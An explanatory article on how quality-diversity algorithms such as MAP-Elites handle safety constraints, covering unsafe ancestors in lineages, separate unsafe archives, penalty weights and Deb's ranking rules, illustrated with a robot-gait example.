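# Constraint handling in quality-diversity search when some niches are unsafe

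## How can an unsafe solution become an ancestor in quality-diversity search?

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a branch of evolutionary computation that looks for a large collection of solutions that behave differently and are each good of their kind, whereas ordinary optimisation returns one best answer or a handful. According to *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020), it usually takes 20 million trials to find about 15,000 effective gaits for a six-legged robot whose gait depends on 36 parameters. A robot with such a collection can turn, change speed, or switch to another gait after damage. Engineers have also used QD search to design soft robots and aerofoils. LORIA's *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists two recent uses in AI: Google's AlphaEvolve, a system for finding new mathematical results, and the search for adversarial prompts for Meta's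 Llama 3.

Evolutionary search makes new candidates by copying and altering existing ones. Each candidate has a genome, which is its description (for the robot, the 36 numbers). A program runs each candidate, gives it a fitness score and picks some candidates as parents. It then makes offspring by randomly changing a genome (mutation) or mixing two genomes (crossover). Traditional versions favour the fittest parents, so the population tends to crowd around a few similar designs.

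QD search avoids the crowding by restricting which solutions compete. It measures a few features of each solution's behaviour, called the descriptor, and divides the space of possible descriptors into niches. A slow gait then has to beat only other slow gaits. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) formally define the goal as maximising quality within every niche N₁ to Nₜ, where the niches together cover the whole behaviour space. All niches count equally.

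The best solution found so far in a niche is its elite, and the stored solutions make up the archive. In the most common designs, the archive is both the final output and the pool from which the search selects parents. An unsafe solution that enters the archive can therefore become a parent, as can any of its offspring that enter later.

### The MAP-Elites loop

The standard QD algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in a few lines of pseudocode. The user chooses a performance measure and a small number of descriptor features, then cuts each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. Each cell is one niche and holds at most one solution. The algorithm fills the first few cells from a batch of random genomes and then repeats five steps:

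1. Draw one of the filled cells at random, each with equal probability. Its occupant is the parent.
2. Copy the parent's genome and mutate it, with or without crossover.
3. Run the child, in simulation or in reality, and record its performance and its descriptor.
4. Find the cell to which that descriptor belongs.
5. Store the child if the cell is empty or if the child performs better than the occupant, which then drops out. Otherwise discard the child.

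None of these steps checks for safety, so an unsafe solution enters the archive as any other does, by being the first to reach a cell or by outscoring the occupant. The first route is easier because an empty cell accepts a solution of any quality. Early in a run, when most of the grid is empty, a poor and unsafe solution can get in just by having an unusual descriptor. Step 1 then gives it the same chance of becoming a parent as the best solution in the archive.

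Giving every solution in the archive an equal chance of becoming a parent is still the norm, and there is some reason for it. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tried favouring high-scoring parents on a simulated walking robot. A moderate bias did no better than a uniform draw. A strong bias cut the QD-score, a total that rises with the number of occupied niches and the quality of the solutions in them, by 43.6 percent in an archive of 1,024 solutions and by 64.4 percent in one of 4,096. With the strong bias, the search covered much less of the behaviour space, while its best score hardly changed.

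Other ways of choosing parents have done better than the uniform draw. In *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, Cully and Demiris (2017) gave each stored solution a "curiosity score", which rises by 1 when one of its children enters the archive and falls by 0.5 when one does not. Choosing parents by this score outperformed every other method they tested. The score does not depend on whether the children are safe, so an unsafe solution whose children keep filling new cells would be chosen as a parent more often than under a uniform draw.

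### Lineages and stepping stones

A lineage is the chain of parents and children that leads to a solution. Mouret and Clune studied lineages in a task where small neural networks had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with a map that sorted the networks by wiring cost and modularity. Most elites had a parent nearby on the map, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But when Mouret and Clune traced four randomly chosen elites all the way back, the lineages passed through many different regions. Four lineages from a self-described preliminary draft are weak evidence for how often this happens. Still, many short steps can cover a long distance, so an unsafe ancestor in one corner of the map can have descendants in another.

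To leave a long lineage, a solution must enter the archive and stay there for a while, but a solution that is likely to enter is not necessarily likely to stay. Calamita and colleagues studied Dominated Novelty Search, a relative of MAP-Elites that has no cells. In every generation, it scores each archived solution and new offspring by its distance from the nearest solutions that are at least as fit, then keeps the highest scorers. On all three of their benchmark tasks, with room for 1,024 solutions in the archive, parents with short lineages were more likely to have a child admitted, while parents with long lineages were more likely to have a child still present 1,000 generations later. These are correlations, and none of the tasks had a safety constraint. Still, they suggest that the number of unsafe solutions admitted would be a poor predictor of how much unsafe ancestry an archive ends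 up with.

In MAP-Elites, by contrast, an elite loses its place only when a better solution lands in the same cell. Otherwise, it can keep producing offspring until the run ends. Replacing it does not remove its descendants from other cells.

A stepping stone is a stored solution whose descendants include solutions that the search would otherwise find late or never. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues give the example of a gait that makes the robot veer right. The gait is useless for walking forwards but decent for turning right, and a small change to it may produce a good forward walk. An unsafe solution can also be a stepping stone, so barring unsafe parents may make the search miss some safe solutions.

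Keeping a single elite per cell can discard stepping stones. Pugh, Soros and Stanley worried that a search might stall if every route to a better solution first led through worse ones. They tried a variant with a second slot in each cell, where a lower-scoring newcomer has a 30 percent chance of being kept, whatever its fitness. An unsafe solution that loses to its cell's elite may therefore still produce offspring from the second slot.

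### Novelty search

QD search grew out of an older method, novelty search, which drops quality altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replaced the fitness score with a measure of how unusual a solution's behaviour is. The novelty of a solution x is its mean distance, in behaviour space, to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

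Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k closest solutions among the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The experimenter chooses k and the distance measure. Solutions in sparser areas score higher, and any solution whose score exceeds a threshold also enters the archive permanently.

Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. At first every attempt ends in a fall, and the search rewards any new way of falling. Once the search has found the simple ways to fall, the robot can score highly only by staying upright for longer, and eventually it walks. If the safety constraint were "do not fall", this search would begin by breeding from a series of unsafe solutions, choosing each because it was unsafe in a new way.

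MAP-Elites selects parents from its archive, so deleting an unsafe entry removes a potential parent. Novelty search selects parents from the current population and uses its archive mainly to record where the search has been. Deleting an unsafe entry from this archive would not stop any solution from reproducing, but it would make the surrounding area look emptier and so raise the novelty score of the next solution to land there.

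### Constraints and two kinds of niche

A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet, commonly written as g(x) ≤ 0 for some measured quantity g. The violation is the amount by which g exceeds zero. For a walking robot, g might be the body's tilt minus the maximum tilt the designer allows. A solution is safe if it meets the safety constraint and unsafe otherwise. Most papers use the terms feasible and infeasible.

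Some authors use "safety constraint" more narrowly. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) reserves the term for cases where a violation during a trial causes an irrevocable loss, such as a wrecked machine or an injured patient. By this definition, a design that only fails a requirement is infeasible, and testing it does no serious harm. The broader sense is more useful for questions of ancestry, since an unsafe solution can produce offspring whether or not its own trial did any damage.

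*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) points out that a crashed simulation or a broken specimen can prevent the experimenter from measuring the size of a violation, so that they learn only that one occurred. A method that ranks unsafe solutions by how close they are to being safe cannot rank solutions for which this measurement is missing.

An unsafe solution's role in an archive depends heavily on its niche. In a mixed niche, which contains both safe and unsafe solutions, a safe newcomer can replace an unsafe elite if it scores higher. In a wholly unsafe niche, every possible solution breaks the constraint, so only another unsafe solution can replace an unsafe elite. Under the ordinary QD objective, the search still tries to fill that niche with the best performer available.

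In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) deliberately created wholly unsafe niches by using constraint violations as the descriptor. The grid had five intervals for each constraint: no violation, up to 0.0001, up to 0.01, up to 1, and above 1. Feasible solutions could land only in one corner of the map, which included the second interval for equality constraints, as a tolerance. Every other cell held only infeasible solutions. The algorithm drew parents uniformly from the whole map, so an infeasible solution in the map was as likely to be chosen as a feasible one. Fioravanzo and Iacca wanted this because they aimed to show what a designer could gain by relaxing a constraint.

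Usually nobody knows in advance which niches contain no safe solutions. A cell may contain safe solutions even if every solution found there so far is unsafe. Mouret and Clune describe a similar ambiguity for empty cells, which may be impossible to fill or which the search may just have missed.

### A five-cell example

In this invented example, a MAP-Elites search sorts a legged robot's gaits by speed into five cells. The safety constraint is that the robot must not fall. Cells 1 to 3 hold walking gaits, from slow to brisk, which are safe. Cell 4 covers speeds too fast for walking and too slow for running, where every gait makes the robot fall. Cell 5 holds running gaits, which are safe. The robot's speed over its first few strides determines the cell, so a gait that ends in a fall still has a descriptor. Each cell keeps the gait with the highest performance score.

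Cell 4 is a wholly unsafe niche. None of the five cells is mixed, although cell 3 would be if some brisk walks also ended in a fall. The search starts from slow walks, and a typical mutation changes a gait's speed only a little, so most children land in their parent's cell or the one beside it. Eventually a brisk walk will have a child that falls. Because cell 4 is empty, the plain loop stores the falling gait there and starts selecting it as a parent. One of its children may then be a run, which is safe by the stated constraint even though its parent fell.

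This example is simplified. On a real robot, a few gaits might be stable at the transition speed, and an occasional large mutation might jump from cell 3 to cell 5 without an intermediate solution that makes the robot fall.

### Four decisions at which safety can enter

A designer can consider safety when deciding whether to run a candidate, store it, breed from it or release it for use. These decisions are easy to confuse in plain MAP-Elites because storing a solution also makes it available as a parent and puts it in the final collection.

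The search decides whether to run a candidate before step 3 of the loop. If the robot exists only in simulation, a fall does no damage and there is little reason to refuse a trial. On real hardware, the trial itself may break a leg. The search then has to predict whether a gait will fall, since the normal way to find out is to try it. Violation avoidance, a method from 2009, looks up the nearest solution that the search has already tried. If that one was unsafe, it rejects the new candidate and generates another, as Kim and colleagues describe. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) still uses it as a comparison method.

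A storing rule has the advantage that it can use a measured result. The robot can try the gait, and if it falls, the gait gets no cell. In *EliteReplay* (2026), a method for training language models, only candidates that a verifier accepts may enter the archive. A safety test would sit at the same point in the search, though this verifier is not meant to catch dangerous behaviour. Each mutation also starts from a verified parent, so the storing rule keeps rejected candidates from becoming parents.

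A quality-diversity (QD) algorithm can store a solution without using it as a parent. Cully and Demiris describe every QD algorithm as a container, which holds the solutions, plus a selection operator, which picks the parents. A designer can therefore keep the falling gait in cell 4 as a record of what happens at that speed and never select it as a parent. Parent eligibility is then set for each stored solution, and being in the archive doesn't guarantee it.

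Another property of a solution is its release eligibility, or whether it may be used after the search. Often a person chooses from the final collection, picking designs for their looks or ease of manufacture. But a damaged six-legged robot can select a replacement gait by itself, so any falling gaits in its collection must be marked as unfit for use beforehand. This release rule protects whoever relies on the robot, but it doesn't affect which solutions breed during the search.

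The usual methods of constraint handling act at different points among these four:

| Method | Run | Store | Breed | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness penalty | No effect | Lowers an unsafe candidate's score in the contest for a cell | No direct effect if the draw is uniform | No effect without a separate check |
| Hard filter | No effect unless it includes a prediction | Can refuse an unsafe candidate a place | Can bar a stored unsafe solution as a parent | Needs its own rule if unsafe solutions stay in the archive |
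| Separate unsafe archive | No effect | Sends unsafe candidates to a second store | Allows parents from both stores | The safe store can supply the final collection |
| Pruning | No effect | Removes a solution after admission | Ends its breeding but leaves its existing offspring | Keeps it out of use if the removal comes in time |

A penalty lowers an unsafe solution's score, so it works only when that solution competes with another for a cell. If the cell is empty, the penalised solution enters it unless the designer adds a minimum score. A hard filter forbids storing unsafe solutions or breeding from them. If it forbids only breeding, an unsafe solution still occupies its cell and could keep a lower-scoring safe one out of a mixed niche.

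The best-known QD method with a separate archive for unsafe solutions is FI-MAP-Elites, which *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) summarises. It keeps one grid of feasible elites and one of infeasible elites, alternates between them when selecting parents, and ranks infeasible solutions by how close they are to feasibility. Each child is tested and placed in the matching grid, so an infeasible parent can have a child in the feasible grid. Not every design with two archives keeps a varied set of infeasible solutions. Most of the systems reviewed in *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019), which generate game levels and similar content, ignored diversity among infeasible solutions.

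Pruning is the only one of the four methods that acts after a solution has entered the archive, when it may already have offspring. Removing the falling gait from cell 4 prevents it from producing more, but a running gait already descended from it stays in cell 5 and continues to produce offspring.

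## Do safe solutions need unsafe ancestors?

In the five-cell example, a rule against breeding from falling gaits would have blocked the route from walking to running, leaving the search to wait for a rare large mutation to reach the safe gaits in cell 5. If there had been a stable gait at every speed, the same rule would not have hindered the search. How much barring unsafe solutions hinders the search therefore depends on how often good safe solutions descend from unsafe ones, and on whether they could have arisen some other way.

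Several studies have traced lineages in QD search and found that good solutions often have unpromising ancestors. These studies recorded the ancestors' scores and behaviour, but not their safety. Most of the evidence on unsafe ancestors comes from work on constrained optimisation outside QD.

### Lineages that run through poor solutions

Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and some arrived at recognisable skulls, cars and butterflies. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley tried to re-evolve such images automatically by always favouring the closest pixel-by-pixel match to the target, but succeeded only with the simplest. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret did far better on the same problem using MAP-Elites (*Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, 2019).

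*Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models*, a doctoral thesis (Gaier, 2020), describes the experiment, in which the target was a 28-by-28-pixel image of a skull. Each genome was a small network that computes a pixel's brightness from its coordinates. MAP-Elites sorted the images by the number of connections in the network and by how novel the image was, as measured by a model trained on the images found so far. The thesis compared it with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves networks towards higher fitness. In 16 runs of each algorithm, NEAT produced only roundish blobs, while MAP-Elites consistently produced skulls, though none matched the target perfectly.

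Gaier then traced the ancestors of one high-scoring skull. The lineage soon reached a blob much like NEAT's. The blob had an odd child that scored worse than the lineage's random founders, but the child probably landed in an empty niche, and the lineage continued from there. Fitness dropped repeatedly along the lineage, each time because a child moved into a new niche, where it did not have to compete with its better parent. The descendants of one low-scoring ancestor took over the highest-scoring niches within a handful of mutations. This evidence comes from a single family tree in a study that Gaier calls preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the search could have reached the skull by another route.

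In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) traced the ancestry of whole populations. They evolved simulated robots of up to 20 modules to travel as far as possible in 20 seconds. MAP-Elites sorted the robots into a grid by their numbers of rigid modules and movable joints. They compared it with an algorithm that selected for fitness alone and one that treated diversity as an extra objective, running each algorithm 30 times with 100,000 evaluations per run. For every robot in the final population, they placed all its ancestors in a separate grid, then measured how many niches the ancestors covered and their total fitness.

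Robots from MAP-Elites had the most varied ancestors. The algorithm with diversity as an objective also kept a fairly varied population, but each robot came from a narrow line. A linear model that used only the two ancestry measures fitted the best fitness with an R² of 0.9084, where 1 is a perfect fit. That figure probably overstates the support for the theory, since the ancestry measures and fitness both rise over a run and would correlate even if neither affected the other. The model was also worse at explaining the differences between the three algorithms.

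In a second, more persuasive experiment, Nordmoen and colleagues moved the final populations to two harder terrains and let evolution continue for 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites did best on both, but the other two algorithms did about as well when they started from its population. The advantage therefore came from the stored solutions, and a safety filter changes which solutions are stored.

In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) looked for stepping stones in a robot navigation task by drawing the search as a network. Each node is a place where robots end up, and each link runs from an ancestor to its offspring, as Ochoa (2024) explains in *Search Trajectories Illuminated*. A node that lies on many of the shortest paths between other nodes is a likely stepping stone. The evidence for such nodes was clearer in MAP-Elites than in an ordinary genetic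 algorithm, especially when the robot's controller had a more direct encoding.

If designers could predict which solutions will make good ancestors, they could admit only the few unsafe ones worth keeping. Calamita and colleagues found that choosing parents by lineage depth, the number of reproduction steps back to a founder, did not improve the search on a simulated four-legged robot, even though parents with long lineages tend to have longer-lasting offspring. With room for 1,024 solutions, the search covered 76.7 percent of the behaviour space when it favoured deep lineages, 76.9 percent when it favoured shallow ones, and 77.3 percent when it drew parents uniformly. These differences were within the spread between runs.

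### A poor ancestor may be perfectly safe

An ancestor can score poorly and still be safe. A slow, steady walk, for example, scores badly on speed, but a safety filter keeps it because it is safe. The filter removes a gait that lunges a long way forward and then falls, even if that gait scores well. A safety filter would therefore keep many of the low-scoring ancestors in these lineages.

Gaier measured fitness, Nordmoen and colleagues measured the variety and total fitness of ancestors, Nadizar and colleagues measured position in a network of descent, and Calamita and colleagues measured depth and survival. None of them recorded whether an ancestor broke a constraint. In the modular-robot study there was little to record, because the simulator made oversized designs permissible by leaving out any module beyond the size limit.

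The lineage studies show that a search can depend on solutions whose value nobody could see at the time. This suggests that some unsafe solutions matter too, but how many depends on the constraint.

### The case against killing unsafe solutions

Zbigniew Michalewicz's 1995 paper *Do Not Kill Unfeasible Individuals* made the classic argument against the "death penalty", the practice of discarding every infeasible solution as soon as it appears. Michalewicz accepted that this can work when the feasible region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two feasible points stays inside it, and takes up a reasonable part of the search space. Otherwise, the first population may contain no feasible solutions, so the search has to start by improving infeasible ones. And when the region has an awkward shape, the search may reach the best solution more easily by passing through infeasible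 solutions.

*An evolutionary solver for linear integer programming* (2014) has examples of the first problem. The task was to find whole numbers that optimize a weighted sum within a set of linear limits. The solver ran 25 times on each benchmark problem, with five niches of five individuals, for 250 generations. In most searches, the violations shrank until a feasible solution appeared, and the objective improved only after that. Every feasible solution in such a run has infeasible ancestors, since at first there was nothing else to breed from. A designer can avoid this by supplying one safe solution at the start, as the robot example does with its slow walks.

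Another reason to keep unsafe solutions is that the best safe solution often lies on the edge of the safe region. A constraint usually matters because the score would keep rising beyond it. In the knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, the best packing tends to leave little weight unused. The same applies within each niche of a QD archive. The fastest safe gait of its kind, for example, may be one in which the robot nearly falls. A small change to an unsafe neighbour may produce such an elite. But the search can also approach the edge from the safe side, so unsafe parents are useful here, though not necessary.

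*The importance of being constrained* (2022) takes the opposite view to Michalewicz. It argues that in most real applications, an infeasible solution describes something physically impossible or mathematically undefined, so it cannot be evaluated and should not guide the search. This is right for a robot with a leg of negative length, which has no gait and therefore no descriptor or niche. But a robot that walks and then falls still produces a score and a descriptor, so the argument does not apply to it.

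According to the same paper, if each of a child's n variables independently breaks its limits with probability p, the chance that the child is infeasible is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, that is 30 percent for the 36 parameters of the six-legged robot and 63 percent for 100 parameters. A search that discards every infeasible child can therefore waste much of its effort.

### Connected regions and islands

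Michalewicz's second problem concerns the shape of the safe region. Two solutions are neighbours if a single ordinary mutation can turn one into the other, and the safe region is connected if a chain of safe neighbours joins every pair of safe solutions. If the region is connected, a search that breeds only from safe solutions, as minimal criteria novelty search does, can in principle reach all of them. Unsafe ancestors may still provide a shorter route where the region bends, but they aren't necessary.

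If the safe region consists of separate islands, the search needs either an unsafe ancestor or a mutation large enough to clear the gap. Suppose that a genome has 100 bits and that mutation flips each bit with probability 1/100. A safe solution on one island differs from the nearest safe solution on the next in k bits. To cross in one jump, a mutation must flip exactly those k bits and leave the rest alone, which has probability

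(1/100)ᵏ · (99/100)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

If the archive stores the unsafe solutions in between, the search can flip the k bits one at a time and in any order. With j bits still to flip, the chance that a child makes progress is (j/100) · (99/100)⁹⁹. The last column below is the sum of the waiting times for j = k down to 1. The figures count only children of the right parent.

| Bits to flip | Average children needed, one jump | Average children needed, step by step |
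|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 27,000 | 410 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 500 |
| 5 | 26 billion | 620 |

If the two solutions differ by one bit, they are neighbours and the archive needs no unsafe solutions. If they differ by two bits, a long search can still succeed without unsafe solutions. At five bits, it has almost no chance of succeeding without them, even with the 20 million trials used in the six-legged robot experiment.

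Robot parameters are usually continuous, and the chance of crossing a gap then depends on its width relative to the typical mutation. If mutation adds normally distributed noise to one parameter, a parent at the edge of a gap two standard deviations wide produces a child on the other side about once in 44 attempts. For a gap of five standard deviations, it does so about once in 3.5 million. A designer can make islands easier to reach by using larger mutations, but more children will then resemble neither parent nor target.

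The table assumes that the archive keeps each intermediate solution long enough to breed from it. Even when the safe region is connected, a chain of safe solutions can break because the search discards any solution that shares a cell with a higher-scoring one. In a mixed niche, the higher-scoring solution may be an unsafe elite, so admitting unsafe solutions can also break a safe chain.

### When unsafe solutions shorten the search

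In *On the usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, Yu and Zhou (2008) derived a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for infeasible solutions to help. They also proved that using infeasible solutions can turn a problem that is hard for an evolutionary algorithm into an easy one. Roughly, a problem is easy if the expected search time grows as a power of the problem's size, and hard if it grows faster than any power.

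The bit-string example shows how such a change can happen. For a genome of n bits and a gap of k bits, crossing the gap in one jump takes around nᵏ children, while crossing it step by step takes around n · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). Both routes are easy if the gap stays at two bits as the genome grows, but if the gap grows in proportion to the genome, only the step-by-step route stays easy.

*Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) revisits the two test problems behind this kind of theory, one where infeasible solutions help and one where they hinder. It concludes that infeasible solutions mainly affect the probability of finding the best solution at all, and have a less important effect on how running time grows. That probability is the more practical measure for QD search, since a run usually has a fixed budget. A five-bit jump has less than a 0.1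 percent chance of happening in 20 million children of the right parent. Without that jump, the user would see an empty niche, with no sign that a safe solution existed there.

Keeping unsafe solutions does not always help. *Analysis of Solution Quality of a Multiobjective Optimization-based Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) proves this for a knapsack problem with n items. The algorithm treats the packing's value and the size of the violation as separate objectives. The proof starts from a population of N solutions that has settled on a safe packing that is good but not the best and an overweight one.

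The algorithm rejects any child more overweight than the stored unsafe packing. A child exactly as overweight is either a copy of that packing or a second overweight packing. To produce the second one, mutation must remove a whole group of about αn/2 items at once, where α is a constant. Since each bit flips with probability 1/n, the chance of this is on the order of (1/n)^(αn/2). Reaching the best packing directly is about as unlikely, and no other child changes the population.

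With 100 items and a group of 10, the chance is around 10⁻²⁰ per child, or about 10⁻¹⁷ per generation with a population of 1,000. The stored unsafe solution doesn't help here because the algorithm rejects everything between it and the goal. An unsafe solution can lead to the goal only if the archive also keeps the solutions in between, so MAP-Elites might do better on the same problem if its descriptor put the intermediate packings in their own cells.

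Unsafe solutions also take up trials. If an archive holds S safe and U unsafe solutions and draws parents uniformly, it picks each safe solution as a parent S/(S + U) times as often as an archive of only the safe solutions would. With 1,000 of each, every step that starts from a safe parent takes twice as many trials on average. This doubling may bring no benefit if the safe region is connected, but it is small compared with the several-thousandfold reduction in trials when unsafe solutions bridge a three-bit gap between two safe islands. Two-population search can limit the slowdown by fixing how often it draws parents from the unsafe population.

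### What to record

Determining which of these cases applies to a given search requires data, which are easy to collect. The program should log every solution's parents, cell, score, safety result and violation, and keep the entry after the solution leaves the archive. Otherwise the log will lack the unsafe ancestors that better solutions have replaced.

Two numbers then follow from walking back through the parent links. One is the share of safe elites that have at least one unsafe ancestor:

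share = (safe elites with an unsafe ancestor) / (all safe elites)

The other measure is the distance, in generations, from a safe elite to its nearest unsafe ancestor. In the five-cell example, the first running gait has a distance of 1 because its parent fell. If its descendants are all safe, its child has a distance of 2 and its grandchild 3.

A high share of safe solutions with unsafe ancestors does not by itself show that those ancestors were necessary. If each ancestor had an independent 5 percent chance of being unsafe, 79 percent of lineages with 30 ancestors would contain an unsafe one by chance. Crossover raises the share further because it gives each solution two parents and many more ancestors. If the random founders were mostly unsafe, nearly every elite will have an unsafe ancestor at the start of its line, which one safe starting solution could have prevented.

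Crossings are therefore worth counting separately. A crossing is a stretch of lineage that starts from a safe solution, passes through one or more unsafe ones and ends at a safe one in a different niche. Several elites may descend from the same crossing, as Gaier's high-scoring images shared one poor ancestor, so each crossing should be counted only once.

A crossing shows that the search went through an unsafe solution, but not that it had to. To check, the designer can sample offspring from safe parents. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, describe a suitable measure, reachability. In their maze and robot-arm tasks, they generated 5,000 offspring from each solution, purely for measurement, and calculated the fraction of 2,500 cells the offspring landed in. For this purpose, the designer would count only safe offspring. If a falling gait's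 offspring reach safe cells that no safe elite's offspring reach, the falling gait is probably a bridge to those cells.

The test needs thousands of trials per solution, so it suits simulation better than hardware. It can also miss rare events. If none of 5,000 offspring reaches a cell, the true chance could still be as high as about 0.06 percent per offspring, which is high enough to matter in a run of 20 million trials. A firmer check is to repeat the search several times with unsafe parents barred, on the same budget, and compare how many safe niches it fills and how good their elites are.

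## What happens when safety is part of fitness?

The gentlest way to discourage unsafe ancestors is to leave the MAP-Elites loop alone and lower the score of any solution that breaks the constraint. Each solution x then competes on

F(x) = f(x) − λ · v(x)

where f(x) is its quality, v(x) is its violation (zero if it is safe) and λ is the penalty weight, a positive number that the designer chooses. The idea is older than evolutionary computation. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, traces it to the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s. It turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one, so almost any search algorithm can use it without modification. In QD search, however, what a penalty achieves depends on whether the niche is mixed or wholly unsafe.

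### The weight in a mixed niche

Suppose that some brisk walks in cell 3 of the five-cell example end in a fall, which makes it a mixed niche. The cell holds a safe gait of quality 0.6, and the search finds an unsafe one of quality 0.9 and violation 0.2. The safe gait keeps the cell only if

0.6 > 0.9 − 0.2λ, which means λ > 1.5.

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call this tipping point the critical penalty coefficient. It is the difference in quality divided by the difference in violation, here 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and it varies between pairs of solutions. If another cell has a safe gait of quality 0.3 and an unsafe one of quality 0.9 and violation 0.05, the safe gait scores higher only when λ exceeds 12. A single weight for the whole archive will therefore be too low for some cells or needlessly high for others.

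Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, showed the effects of both errors in ordinary optimisation. Deb ran a genetic algorithm 50 times at each of several weights to design a cheap welded beam, with four dimensions to choose and five constraints to meet. Thirteen of the runs with a weight of 1 never found a feasible design, and only three came within 10 percent of the best known cost. With much larger weights, every run found a feasible design, but the result was usually more than 50 percent worse than the best known. The first feasible design to appear had such an advantage that its copies took over the population.

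MAP-Elites probably suffers less from a high weight on safety than Deb's algorithm did, because a solution that wins one cell cannot displace solutions in other cells. In niches with both safe and unsafe solutions, however, it can still lose unsafe elites that would have led to a separate region of safe solutions.

The usual advice is to follow the minimum penalty rule, which Coello Coello describes as keeping the penalty just high enough that no unsafe solution comes out best. The search can then approach the edge of the safe region from both sides. To apply the rule exactly, the designer would have to know where that edge lies, and often the only way to find out is to run a simulation.

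### Static, dynamic and adaptive weights

A static weight stays the same throughout the run, but a static scheme can still need many parameters. One that Coello Coello reviews sets a different weight for each level of violation of each constraint, and needs 30 parameters for six constraints with two levels each.

A dynamic weight changes with time, normally upwards. Joines and Houck used

λ(t) = (C · t)ᵃ

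where t is the generation number, C is 0.5 and a is 1 or 2. The search can explore unsafe solutions early and comes under growing pressure to leave them. Coello Coello reports that the results depended heavily on the constants, and that the method often settled on an infeasible solution or on a feasible one far from the best. Runarsson and Yao give a reason for expecting trouble. While the weight is low, the search heads for the best solution regardless of safety, which helps only if the best safe solution is nearby.

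An adaptive weight changes in response to the search's results. In Bean and Hadj-Alouane's version, the program checks whether the best solution in each of the last k generations was feasible. It divides the weight λ by a constant if all of them were, and multiplies λ by a different constant if none were.

Both kinds of changing weight need care in an archive. Suppose the unsafe gait in cell 3 arrives while λ is 0.5 and scores 0.8. If the program stores only that score, the gait will keep beating safe gaits of quality 0.6 long after λ has passed 1.5. The program should store quality and violation separately and recompute the score at every contest. Even then, raising λ does not bring back a safe gait that the cell discarded earlier, so the search has to find it again.

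Bean and Hadj-Alouane's adaptive rule adjusts the penalty weight based on whether the single best solution is safe, which is little guide to the safety of a thousand separate cells. A designer could give each cell its own weight, but in a niche where every solution is unsafe, that weight would keep growing while the same gait stayed in place.

The evidence does not clearly favour the more elaborate schemes. Deb cites a comparison by Michalewicz and Schoenauer in which a plain static penalty was more robust across problems. Coello Coello cites a study of four engineering problems in which adaptive weights beat a constant one, although the best adaptive scheme varied by problem.

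### Ranking without a weight

Deb's own answer was to do without λ. The algorithm compares solutions in pairs, under three rules:

1. A safe solution beats an unsafe one.
2. Of two safe solutions, the one with higher quality wins.
3. Of two unsafe solutions, the one with the smaller violation wins.

None of the rules adds quality to violation, so nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. MAP-Elites could use these rules in step 5, when it compares a new solution with a cell's current occupant. The safe gait of quality 0.6 would then beat the unsafe gait of quality 0.9, and would also beat one of quality 0.99 that broke the constraint only slightly.

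Runarsson and Yao thought this too strict. Their method, stochastic ranking, sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours in the list. If both are safe, it compares their quality. Otherwise, with probability P it compares their quality, and with probability 1 − P it compares how much they violate the constraints. Setting P to 0 puts every unsafe solution below every safe one, as Deb's rules do.

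They tested the method on 13 benchmark problems, with 30 runs on each. Setting P to 0 gave worse results than setting it to 0.45 on six problems and roughly equal results on the rest. In one of the six, the safe region consists of many disconnected spheres, and the search can move between them through unsafe solutions. Raising P to 0.475 improved many of the results but made one problem much harder, and only six of 30 runs on it found a feasible solution. At 0.45, stochastic ranking also beat Joines and Houck's dynamic penalty with a = 1 on ten of the 13 problems, by every measure they reported.

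These results come from populations where each solution is compared many times, so one lucky win has little effect. A MAP-Elites cell holds only one solution, and each challenger is compared with it once. If P is 0.45, a safe elite survives a challenge from an unsafe gait of higher quality with probability 0.55, and survives five such challenges only about 5 percent of the time. Stochastic ranking would probably work better in cells that hold several solutions.

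A designer can also treat safety as a second objective. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good in both quality and violation and better in at least one. In cell 3, the safe gait has lower violation and the unsafe gait has higher quality, so neither dominates. A cell that stores every non-dominated solution would keep both and let both be parents, but a cell that holds only one solution needs another rule to choose between them. The robot-learning method Guided Safe Shooting uses this kind of comparison to choose parents. Runarsson and Yao doubted that a second objective makes the problem easier, since the designer still has to balance the two objectives.

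### An unsafe elite with no safe rival

The size of the penalty hardly matters in a niche where every solution is unsafe. If the unsafe gait with quality 0.9 and violation 0.2 belongs to cell 4, where every gait makes the robot fall, it scores 0.6 when λ is 1.5 and −19.1 when λ is 100. Plain MAP-Elites stores it in either case, and only another unsafe gait can replace it. No finite penalty will empty the cell, and neither will Deb's rules, because the cell has no safe solution to replace the unsafe one.

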